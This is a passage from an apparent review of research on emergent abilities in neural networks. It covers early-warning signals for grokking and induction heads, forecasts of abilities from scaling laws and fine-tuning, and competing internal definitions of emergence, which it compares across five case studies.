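### Early changes that happen in every run

Billa's study of effective rank lacks this kind of check. On the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), effective rank reached its early low point before the ability appeared, at all six network sizes and with all three seeds. But the low point comes early on every task, and Billa classed these three as hard because the networks took thousands of steps to learn them, so almost any early event would have come before the ability. The networks often learned easy tasks, such as copying a few tokens, while the rank was still falling, so the low point came too late to give warning.

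The result from a larger model has the same weakness. Pythia-2.8B got 0% on a set of logical deduction puzzles until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its effective rank on the puzzles reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa counts this as a warning about 49,000 steps ahead. But the rank fell to a similar low in Pythia-410M, whose accuracy on the puzzles peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, so a forecast based on the rank would have been the same for both models. Effective rank also failed to predict which of the hard tasks a network would learn first.

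The local learning coefficient did not provide even this kind of warning. It peaked at about step 400 and then declined continuously. However, Billa estimated it for all the tasks together, so an estimate for a single task might work better.

Billa also trained probes to read the right answer from networks that could not yet reliably produce it. At the last checkpoint before the smallest network passed 50% accuracy on multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit one, the network got 44% of the answers right, while a probe got 76% of the tokens right. An answer counts as right only if all its tokens are right. Most of the answers have three digits, and 0.76³ is about 0.44, so the network may have been as good as the probe at individual digits. The gap is more convincing for copying five tokens, where the network got no answers completely right and the probe got 81% of the tokens right. Even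 there, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself, since probes could compare two numbers well using the activations of an untrained network.

Yang's clustering signal crosses its threshold thousands of steps before grokking, but it also did so in all three networks trained without weight decay, none of which grokked within 50,000 steps. Forecasting grokking therefore also requires knowing the weight decay, which by itself predicted most of the timing in these experiments. Networks took about 8,900 steps to grok with a weight decay of 1.0 and about 147,000 with 0.1. Yang also tested the signal as a general warning of changes in the course of training, using networks that learn from images. It moved about eight epochs before a standard measure of the representations did. But this test used one seed per condition, and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results.

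*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. This measure rose before grokking at every learning rate tested, on both a command-following task and a nested-bracket task. On the command-following task, the step at which it rose closely predicted the step at which the model grokked (R² = 0.99). All 11 runs in that fit grokked, so the fit can't give a false-alarm rate. The early peak in synergy that Clauw and colleagues suggested as a predictor also lacks a false-alarm rate.

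Howe's work on grokking shows that retrospective results can mislead. In a collection of 466 runs, one signal that needed no labelled data appeared to give 34,200 steps' warning. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to detect mainly which runs Howe had altered. In another part of the collection, no method kept false alarms below 5%, because networks that would never generalise showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to.

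### Timing from the training settings

For induction heads, a developer can estimate the date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used only two settings, the number of passages in each update (the batch size, B) and the number of tokens in each passage (the context size, C). Induction heads begin to form after about

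U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates. Each update covers BC tokens, so in terms of training data the formula becomes

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens. The predicted and observed values of N correlated at 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of parameters made no significant difference, which agrees with the finding that even tiny Pythia models form induction heads.

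Even with a correlation this high, the formula's predictions can still be far off, because the number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Pythia models train on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per update, so the formula predicts that induction will appear after about 0.8 billion tokens. But Howe found almost no induction in Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether the heads form at all. They trained 60 small models on text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency, F, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage followed by some other token. Reliability, R, is how often that same token follows again. The boundary between models with and without induction heads lay near

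R = 0.156 F^−0.378.

For the heads to form, copying has to be right about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens offer a chance to copy, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. In a further experiment with artificial languages, the heads did not form by the main measure when each token was independent of the one before, even at the highest levels of repetition.

This forecast comes much earlier than Howe's and requires no access to the network's activations, but it gives the same onset time for every seed. Howe's 30 networks shared their settings, yet the slowest took 31% longer than the fastest. A developer could use the settings to make a rough estimate of the onset, then use the previous-token head to refine it during the run. The percolation account also predicts timing from the data, but only how the onset shifts as the number of properties grows.

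### Forecasts that don't look inside the model

The simplest external forecast uses the training loss. If an ability appears below a certain loss, as Du and colleagues found for MMLU, a developer can extrapolate the loss curve to predict when a model will reach that loss. But someone has to find the threshold first, usually from models that already have the ability. Models with nearly the same loss can also perform very differently on tasks, according to evidence cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

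Smaller models often score zero, which makes it hard to extrapolate from them. One solution is to measure very low success rates more precisely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2024) kept sampling answers until one passed, and predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's code-writing score to within 0.05% before training it.

Another solution is to give the small models help in the prompt. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates how accuracy depends on model size and the amount of help, then uses this relationship to predict a large model's accuracy without help. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. A third method, in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), trains a network to extrapolate from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was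 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional curve. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast an ability from models that are still guessing. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models rise above chance, and the more examples they get, the weaker the models that can do it. For a model with pretraining loss L, they describe accuracy as

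A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the accuracy before the ability appears, A is how steeply it then rises, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning on D examples moves the threshold to

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on different amounts of data, fitted the curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives a forecast for models with no fine-tuning, along with a range of uncertainty.

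They tried it on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, using models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The predicted thresholds were all within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases the forecast worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. But an error of 0.1 is not negligible. If loss is proportional to compute^−0.05, for example, getting from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 2.7 times as much compute. The tests were retrospective, since stronger models had already passed all four benchmarks, but the fits used only models that had not yet acquired the ability.

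### Do internal signals add accuracy or lead time?

Howe compared the internal signal with the loss on the same runs. The internal signal gave earlier warning than the loss but did not rank the networks any better. There is no similar comparison with the newer external methods, which forecast scores on ordinary benchmarks.

The external methods can also forecast much further ahead. Howe's alarm goes off when a network needs about 1.2 times as much training as it has had so far, whereas Snell and colleagues could sometimes forecast ahead by a factor of four. Their method also works for abilities whose mechanism nobody knows. Because it can use weaker models, a developer could get a forecast before paying for a larger one, while an alarm inside a training run comes only after the run has started.

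An internal signal is more useful when models trained with identical settings turn out differently, as the small Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied did. A forecast based only on size can at best give the odds that such a model will learn to continue a repeated string. However, the relevant attention patterns appeared at the same checkpoint as the ability, both for this task and for completing a sentence with the right person's name. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a warning shorter than that could have gone unnoticed.

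The evidence across model sizes is limited. Howe checked public checkpoints of seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, with up to about a billion parameters, and found that the previous-token head formed before copying began in all of them. In OLMo 2, for example, the head was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the model could not copy at all. These models can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, because each set of settings had only one run. Billa found that effective rank developed in much the same way in Pythia models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore use a small model to predict a large model's effective rank, but not when the large model will acquire an ability.

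None of these studies tested an internal forecast on a frontier model, and Howe names several obstacles. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor like the previous-token head. A change in the training recipe can shift the timing, so a developer would have to recalibrate the alarm. Developers also usually train their largest model only once, without a blocked copy on which to measure false alarms. They could train small blocked models by removing the data an ability depends on. But nobody has tested whether a false-alarm rate measured in small models holds for a large one.

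## Are internal definitions of emergence testable, or do they rename learning?

Internal definitions of emergence can answer much of the charge that they only rename learning, because some networks learn their tasks and still fail the definitions. It is harder to show that "emergent" is a better description than "learned in a compact form". Howe's forecasts of when a network would start copying would work just as well if nobody called copying emergent. A sceptic could say much the same about grokking or OthelloGPT, arguing that the word adds nothing to researchers' accounts of what the networks learned.

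### The charge of redescription

A network that does well on a huge range of new inputs can't have stored every answer, so it must contain something more compact than a list of answers. If emergence only requires compressed structure, then generalisation nearly guarantees it, and calling an ability emergent adds almost nothing to the observation that the network generalises.

Researchers also tend to find the structure after the fact. A large network has thousands of attention heads and an unlimited number of directions in its activations, so someone who tries enough summaries will probably find one that fits. Liu and Zhang warn in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) that picking the best of many candidates can favour a summary that fits the data at hand but fails on new data.

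Krakauer and colleagues themselves criticise other people's claims of emergence for renaming learning. They write that most features of language models, including generalisation and sudden gains on benchmarks, have little to do with emergence in any technical sense, and that learning, inference, compression and perhaps development describe them adequately. But their own conditions for emergence include compression and generalisation. Their definition avoids the same objection only if the summary variables it requires add something to those two ideas.

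Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell see a further complication in engineered systems, all of which have to screen off details. Someone using a pocket calculator doesn't need to know the voltages inside it, but people rarely call its arithmetic emergent, because engineers designed it to do arithmetic. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, though no design, learning or selection process aimed at that. Trained networks fall somewhere in between. Training favours induction heads because they lower the loss, but nobody specified them. The researchers say they would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, but they give no test for distinguishing such training from training that lets a new structure form.

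### Summaries that are too easy to find

A definition based on coarse-graining also has to exclude trivial cases. The simplest is merging all of a system's states into one. The resulting description predicts its own future perfectly, because its only state always leads to itself. The usual consistency check is whether running the system and then merging its states gives the same result as merging first and then running the simplified system. The one-state description passes this check too, because both orders end in that single state.

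Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a simple causal model and a detailed one still agree after an experimenter intervenes. According to Liu and Zhang, merging everything into one state also satisfies this requirement, since no intervention can produce a mismatch. The remedy for a neural network is to require the simple model to reproduce the network's answers too. A model with a single state would fail because it would give the same answer to 2 + 2 as to 556 + 497.

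Liu and Zhang's own framework uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. A coarse-graining shows emergence if it belongs to an allowed class, does more than rename the states, and improves some chosen property of the description. The ban on renaming excludes an exact copy of the system, but not merging all states into one, which discards nearly everything. Only the choice of allowed coarse-grainings can exclude that merger, and the framework leaves this choice to each field.

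One property they suggest is predictive information per bit of memory. In a sequence of ones and zeros where two zeros never occur in a row, a forecaster who remembers the last ten symbols stores about 6.9 bits and gets about 0.25 bits of information about the future, or 0.04 per bit stored. A forecaster who remembers only the last symbol gets the same information from 0.92 bits, or 0.27 per bit stored. The one-state merger stores and predicts nothing, so its ratio is 0/0, and the formula excludes it by requiring some memory.

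Other properties improve for less interesting reasons. Liu and Zhang merged a network of 450 nodes into its nine communities, which raised the share of possible links that were present from 2% to 75%. They counted this, together with rises in two related measures, as the emergence of cohesion. But a link between communities differs from a link between nodes, and they acknowledge that the rise doesn't show better communication. In a second network, whose communities formed a ring, all three measures fell. Liu and Zhang concede that without independent reasons for the choices involved, their criterion may establish only that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure". They advise researchers to justify the property and the constraints before selecting a coarse-graining.

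The final answer is another trivial summary of a neural network's activations, and it is harder to exclude. Many patterns of activation lead to the same answer, so the answer is a coarse-graining of them. Once it is known, the activations add nothing to a prediction of the output. This is equally true of a network that has memorised every sum. Krakauer and colleagues' criterion therefore makes sense only if the variables are ones the network computes on the way to its answer, such as the carry in an addition problem, and if a stated rule leads from the question through those variables to the answer.

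### Networks that learn and still fail

Some networks have learned their task without forming a compact, reusable model of their data that would explain their success. For example, the transformers trained on the shortest routes through Manhattan and on planetary orbits both made accurate predictions, but the separate claim that they had formed such a model failed.

Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained neural cellular automata, each to judge whether strings belonged to an artificial language. These networks are grids of cells that repeatedly update themselves by one learned rule. For four languages with nesting, such as matched brackets, the cells' activity formed an ordered pattern, with a variance between 0.10 and 0.20. For two simple languages without nesting, it stayed almost flat, with a variance of 0.005 or less, although the automata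 learned those languages too. They were also much easier (one consisted of strings of the letter a), so the flat activity may reflect easy tasks rather than a lack of nesting. A difficult language without nesting would have been a better control.

A score can also rise suddenly without giving any reason to look for a new structure, as it did when Schaeffer and colleagues created a jump by applying a cutoff to a smoothly falling error.

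The objection that researchers can always find some structure after the fact is weaker when they describe the structure first. Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal of belief states from theory before looking for it in a transformer, and Howe published the forecasting rule before training the networks for the blind tests. Researchers found the circular method of modular addition only by taking apart a trained network, but they could still test its consequences, such as what should happen to the loss when they removed everything except five frequencies.

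Removing a structure shows whether the network uses it, and testing the network on unfamiliar inputs helps show what kind of structure it is. An induction circuit should continue repeated sequences of random tokens, and a network that carries digits should be able to add numbers longer than those in its training data if it has enough layers. We can't make such predictions from the statement "the network learned to copy" until we specify what it learned.

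Internal definitions of emergence are testable, but researchers don't have to use the word "emergence". Someone could define "learned" strictly, to mean that the network has formed a few variables that predict its answers, including its mistakes, and that still work on new inputs. That definition is close to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's criterion for emergence, and testing it would take the same experiments. "It learned a circuit" is a weaker claim, because researchers can identify a circuit without showing that the rest of the network adds nothing to the prediction once the circuit's variables are known.

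### From detection to prediction

Riedl and Rosas grade claims of emergence by five levels of evidence: detection, localisation, causal identification, control and prediction. Research on induction heads has reached all five, at least in small models. Researchers detect copying with repeated random tokens, locate the heads by their attention scores, and use ablation to show that the network relies on them. They can make the heads form earlier or later by changing the training data, and they can use the growth of a previous-token head to predict when copying will start.

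The synergistic core, the group of attention heads with high measured synergy in the middle layers of language models, has not got as far. Riedl and Rosas credit it with the first four rungs, citing the experiments that switched off or fine-tuned heads. They list only conjectures for prediction. The evidence for the causal rung is also weaker than their table suggests, because those experiments did not separate the effect of a head's synergy from the effect of its position.

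Riedl and Rosas at least state what would refute their conjectures. One concerns a task's synergistic depth, meaning how far the answer depends on considering several facts jointly. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, and only the combination of distance and purpose shows that the car has to come too. They predict that models' accuracy will fall as synergistic depth increases, even among tasks that people find equally difficult. If accuracy is unrelated to depth, the conjecture is wrong. They also predict that models trained to write out their reasoning will show less synergy in each pass through the network than ordinary models, because the text does some of the combining of facts. Equal or greater synergy would count against this prediction.

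An ability can rank high on the ladder without being emergent. A researcher could detect that a network had memorised 556 + 497, find where it stored the sum, delete it, replace it with a wrong answer and predict the resulting mistake. That would be excellent evidence that the network was using a stored fact. The ladder measures how well researchers have supported an explanation, so a definition of emergence still has to specify which explanations count.

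### A broader definition and a narrower one

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, would count far more abilities as emergent. On his account, an ability such as recognising cats is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of individual neurons. He treats scale, sudden jumps and delayed generalisation as only accompanying features. He imagines that developers had trained only very large models. Nobody would know that small models lacked the abilities, and the score-based definition could not be applied without small-model scores to compare, but the abilities would still exist and have the same causes.

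This is a good argument against defining emergence by model size. But Havlík's own definition is the most open to the objection that it only renames learning, since a network that memorises its training data also has an ability that none of its neurons has. He maintains that a mechanistic explanation would not remove emergence, because nobody could deduce the behaviour of the whole system from a description of each neuron's activity. Modular addition is at least a partial counterexample, because researchers used one network's weights and activations to derive a formula that slightly outperforms the network. Havlík could correctly reply that they needed a trained network to start from, but then his claim is about predicting the outcome of training.

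Zichao Wei goes to the other extreme and requires global order to arise from local interactions. Each part may respond only to a neighbourhood of fixed size, all parts must follow the same rule, no outside procedure may coordinate them, and all must update at once. Attention lets a token draw on any earlier token, so Wei classes it as global coordination, which means a transformer fails this test whatever it has learned.

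Wei's main automaton meets the conditions with only 18,658 parameters. It learned to recognise valid arithmetic expressions of up to 12 tokens and was then 100% accurate on expressions of up to 1,000. The pattern on its grid correlated at 0.71 with the table that CKY, a standard parsing algorithm, fills in to show which stretches of an expression form valid units. When Wei reset the grid to zero partway through a calculation, the pattern grew back. However, the long valid expressions were flat, so a program that remembers only the previous token could check them. The automaton failed on brackets nested two or more deep until Wei trained a version on more examples of them.

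The constraints also apply only while the automaton is running. Gradient descent found its rule by using an error signal from one corner of the grid to adjust weights that all the cells share, which is a form of outside coordination. For language models, the definition depends only on architecture, so it can't distinguish a transformer that memorises sums from one that computes them by adding angles on a circle.

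### A definition based on changing mechanisms

Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proposes a definition closer to the one in Krakauer and colleagues' paper. It concerns a series of models, which can differ in size, training time or some other quantity. An ability is mechanistically emergent if it depends almost entirely on an internal mechanism, and if that mechanism approaches a form that is qualitatively different from the one at small scale. The evidence should include:

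- a simple feature or circuit that predicts the ability
- an ablation that removes the ability
- a patching experiment, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, that restores it
- a reduced mathematical model that predicts the threshold

Zhao names induction heads and the circuits for modular arithmetic as examples. The definition excludes jumps that come only from the metric, because it requires the mechanism to change. Its weak point is the phrase "qualitatively different", which it gives no way to measure. A network that goes from using five frequencies for addition to using six has changed its mechanism, but the definition doesn't determine whether the change is large enough. The definition also refers to a limit that real models never reach. Zhao answers that a finite model will have the ability once its combined errors are smaller than the margin by which the ideal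 model passes. The formula for those errors is only schematic, so it can't yet give a value.

### Five cases

The definitions give different answers for most of the cases in this debate. The table leaves out Havlík's definition, under which every ability listed would count as emergent, and Zichao Wei's, under which nothing found in a transformer would. "Not shown" means the evidence is missing, so the answer could still be yes.

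| Case | Wei and colleagues (scores) | Krakauer and colleagues (summary variables) | Lubana and colleagues (shared structure) | Riedl and Rosas (synergy) | Zhao (new mechanism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not measured | Not shown |
| Copying by induction heads | Only between one-layer and deeper models | Yes, on the evidence | Unclear | Not measured | Yes |
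| Grokking of modular addition | Does not apply | Yes, on the evidence | No | Predicted, not confirmed | Yes |
| Legal moves in OthelloGPT | Does not apply | Close to yes, though they are unconvinced | Not shown | Not measured | Not shown |
| The synergistic core | Does not apply | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, in their view | Not shown |

To test whether three-digit addition is emergent, Wei and colleagues needed only the scores of small and large models. The internal definitions require an account of how GPT-3 adds, which nobody has published.

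Even tiny two-layer models can learn to copy, so the score-based definition doesn't count copying as emergent, while internal definitions can still count it. Lubana and colleagues also require several tasks to improve together. Copying may not meet that requirement, because a model still learned to supply new answers from examples when researchers suppressed its copying. The result of a synergy test could depend on what is treated as the parts. Whether two tokens match depends on both tokens, so a test that treats tokens as the parts would probably find synergy. If the parts are attention heads, the test could find redundancy instead, because several heads may do the same job.

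The grokking network does not meet Lubana and colleagues' definition, but only because it had a single task. Wei and colleagues compare models of different sizes, so their definition does not cover a single network that changes during training. No one has yet properly tested the switch to synergy that Riedl and Rosas predict.

The disagreement over OthelloGPT is partly about evidence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell consider the causal evidence weak, despite the editing experiments. Lubana and colleagues, like Zhao, would instead ask for a record of how the board representation formed, but the main studies examined finished networks.

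The synergistic core is a pattern across a whole model, not an ability, so the score-based definition doesn't apply to it. Nobody has identified a variable that its heads compute, so it doesn't meet Krakauer and colleagues' criterion either. The evidence is incomplete even under Riedl and Rosas' definition, because they require synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes, and the study measured the information pairs of heads carry about the size of their own next outputs.

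### How much of this can researchers do?

Testing an internal claim of emergence requires working out part of a mechanism, while a score-based claim needs a benchmark and several models. The clear successes with internal claims all involve small networks or narrow abilities with a rule that fits in a few lines. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found that even a language model's simple responses seem to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe faithfully.

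Interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2026, Anthropic's team wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, describes in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, how his team moved to "a more pragmatic vision" of the field. The information measures have the same problem. To keep exact calculations manageable, Riedl and Rosas suggest grouping attention heads into a few functional modules, which requires some knowledge of what the heads do.

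Applying an internal definition requires only the variables behind one ability, not a complete account of the model, and researchers have found those variables for copying and modular addition. It is harder to show that an ability fails the definition. If the shortest description anyone can find of an ability is enormous, the network may have no simple summary, or researchers may have missed it. They could rule out a good summary in the Manhattan networks because they already knew it should contain the current intersection. Nobody knows what the right summary would be for writing a mathematical proof or repairing a large program, so researchers can't yet show that these abilities fail the definition.
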